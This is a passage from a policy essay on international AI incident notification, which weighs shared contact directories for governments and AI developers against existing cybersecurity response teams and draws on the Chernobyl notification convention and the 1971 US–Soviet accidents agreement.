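After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments quickly agreed on how to warn each other of nuclear accidents. They adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it took effect in October because only three countries had to accept it first. It requires each party to name a contact that can send and receive warnings at all times. But the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could manage the list of contacts. AI has no equivalent agency, so governments that wait for a disaster might still be negotiating over who should host the list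 when they need to use it.

None of the existing hosts includes both China and the developers. The UN directory can reach China but can't list OpenAI, while the institutes and the OECD can probably list OpenAI but not reach China. Two linked lists would therefore work better than one. Governments could name their AI offices in the UN directory, and a smaller group could keep the developers' numbers. The Paris Call signers seem best placed to start the second list, since ten companies have already agreed to share alerts. They would need to let any government in the UN directory request a company's number, or the poorest countries would again have no one to contact.

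Such a joint list would still lack Google, Meta and the Chinese developers at first. The manager could add their published security contacts, marked as unconfirmed, rather than leave their entries blank.

### Separate AI emergency contacts, or the existing cyber ones

Proponents of an AI channel generally want more than a telephone number. Sun Chenghao suggests designated points of contact, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency communication procedures, to help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Triolo wants dedicated technical staff. If every country adopted these ideas, each would in effect have a national AI emergency contact available day and night.

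A separate directory of AI contacts could duplicate existing arrangements, since most countries already have a similar contact in their CSIRT. The EU and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord raised the same concern about the UN directory. Small governments could also forget to update their entry in another list. If all 125 states in the UN directory staffed a separate AI desk around the clock, at about five jobs each, they would need 625 people to handle what might be a few calls a week.

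How much an AI list would duplicate existing lists depends on which incidents it covers. A CSIRT can deal with break-ins by rogue agents. But Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria on a more varied set of ten incidents, and only two of them, the spying campaign and the exposed database, clearly involved a breach of computer security.

That suggests countries need a separate AI function more than a separate AI directory. If a country keeps an AI specialist on call behind its CSIRT's duty desk, its UN directory entry needs only one extra line, such as "for AI incidents, ask for the AI duty specialist". The country would pay a few on-call allowances instead of five new salaries.

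Ruhl allows for something similar between the United States and China, either a dedicated AI hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the lines they already have. The model is the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about certain accidents with nuclear weapons. They already had a hotline, and the agreement gave them rules on when to use it. Most countries are in a similar position with AI, since they have telephones and duty officers but haven't agreed on what to report.

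The strongest reason for a separate contact is that in some countries the CSIRT is part of an intelligence agency, and a foreign AI developer may hesitate to trust it with details of an unreleased model. Governments in those countries have good reason to name a civilian AI institute as a second contact, provided that the institute answers at night and the two offices tell each other about every report.

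A directory of company contacts would duplicate much less. FIRST has some company teams, and the Frontier Model Forum connects its own members. The Straits Times also describes private-sector involvement as missing from the US–China plan. A duty officer in Beijing or Washington who receives an alert will need to reach a developer within minutes, and neither government has explained how the officer would do so.
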